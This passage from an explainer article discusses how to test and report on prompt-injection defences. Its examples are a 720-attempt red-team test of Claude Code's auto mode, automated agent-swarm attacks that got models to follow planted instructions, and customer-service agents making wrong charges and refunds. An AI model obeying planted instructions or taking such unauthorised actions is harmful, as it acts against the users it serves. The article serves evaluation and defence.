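> Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, using Claude Code 2.1.205 in auto mode. No run led to an irreversible harmful action. The testers had optimised the attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7. If the judge missed nothing and the scenarios are a fair sample, we can be 95% confident that ten attempts against a given model would succeed at least once in no more than 4.1% of similar scenarios. With auto mode off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded, so the test shows little about what auto mode added.

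The claim should name Claude Code because auto mode has since spread to other Claude apps. In a note added to the article on 22 October, Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on several plans the following week, and that the article's data were only for Claude Code. Anyone who cites the 720 attempts as evidence about the other apps needs a reason to think those apps behave like Claude Code.

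### Who should test, and what to fix in advance

A developer knows its guardrail best and can give testers the most access, but it profits from a good result. The AI Security Institute recommends that third parties either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered. Kaur would have them judge whether the test could support the claim. Paying an outside company, as Anthropic did, removes only part of the conflict of interest, because the developer still chooses the tester and may decide what to publish. A contract that lets the tester publish its own account would help.

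Testers need skill as well as independence. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that human red-teaming may be close to its limit, especially on Google's Gemini models. Their stronger automated attacker still reliably got models to follow planted instructions, including models that had seemed robust on public benchmarks. The researchers work at Google DeepMind, so a developer's own staff can produce unwelcome results. Their attacker pursued harmless goals, which models may be less likely to resist, so its success doesn't measure the risk of theft or fraud. But it suggests that buyers should ask whether the testers, human or automated, have recently broken a comparable system.

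Preregistration means publishing the plan before the test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes it as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation" and reports that the choice of scoring method can create or reverse an apparent effect on safety. A red team has similar freedom if it can reduce its count from one success to zero by deciding after the attack that the scenario was unrealistic.

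A plan can cover products that don't exist yet. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes researchers who, on 25 March 2026, fixed their data, settings, exclusion rules, thresholds and criteria for which future models would qualify. They then tested the six qualifying models released afterwards. A guardrail's developer could likewise commit to testing each major release. An adaptive red team can fix its budget, success rule, exclusion rules and stopping point in advance, though it can't list its attacks.

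Held-out attacks on a hosted model pass through the developer's servers, so the developer has to agree not to study or train on them. Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep collections of such attacks and control access to them. NIST has begun a similar programme for ordinary evaluations, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, using official test data that developers don't see beforehand. It starts with models that interpret images and text, not agents.

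### How much to disclose

If testers publish their attacks, outsiders can check whether the attacks were fair and whether the judge scored them correctly. But criminals can then use the attacks, and developers can train against them, which makes them less useful for later tests.

Testers can publish a table with one row per scenario, giving the type of technique, the entry point and the number of successful runs, without revealing how any attack works. They can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the attack files, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. When they retire the set and release the files, readers can use the fingerprint to confirm that these are the originals.

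Transcripts are harder to release safely, because transcripts of prompt-injection tests usually contain the attack, but they can show what final scores alone do not. For example, researchers at Princeton University analysed transcripts from customer-service agents and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. The AI Security Institute suggests sharing the full safety argument with relevant third parties and perhaps publishing a redacted version. A red team could similarly give an auditor every transcript and publish the auditor's count of scoring errors.

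Few of the details missing from the public account of the 720 attempts need to be secret. An attacker would gain almost nothing from knowing how many hours the testers worked, how many techniques they used or how often their judge was wrong.
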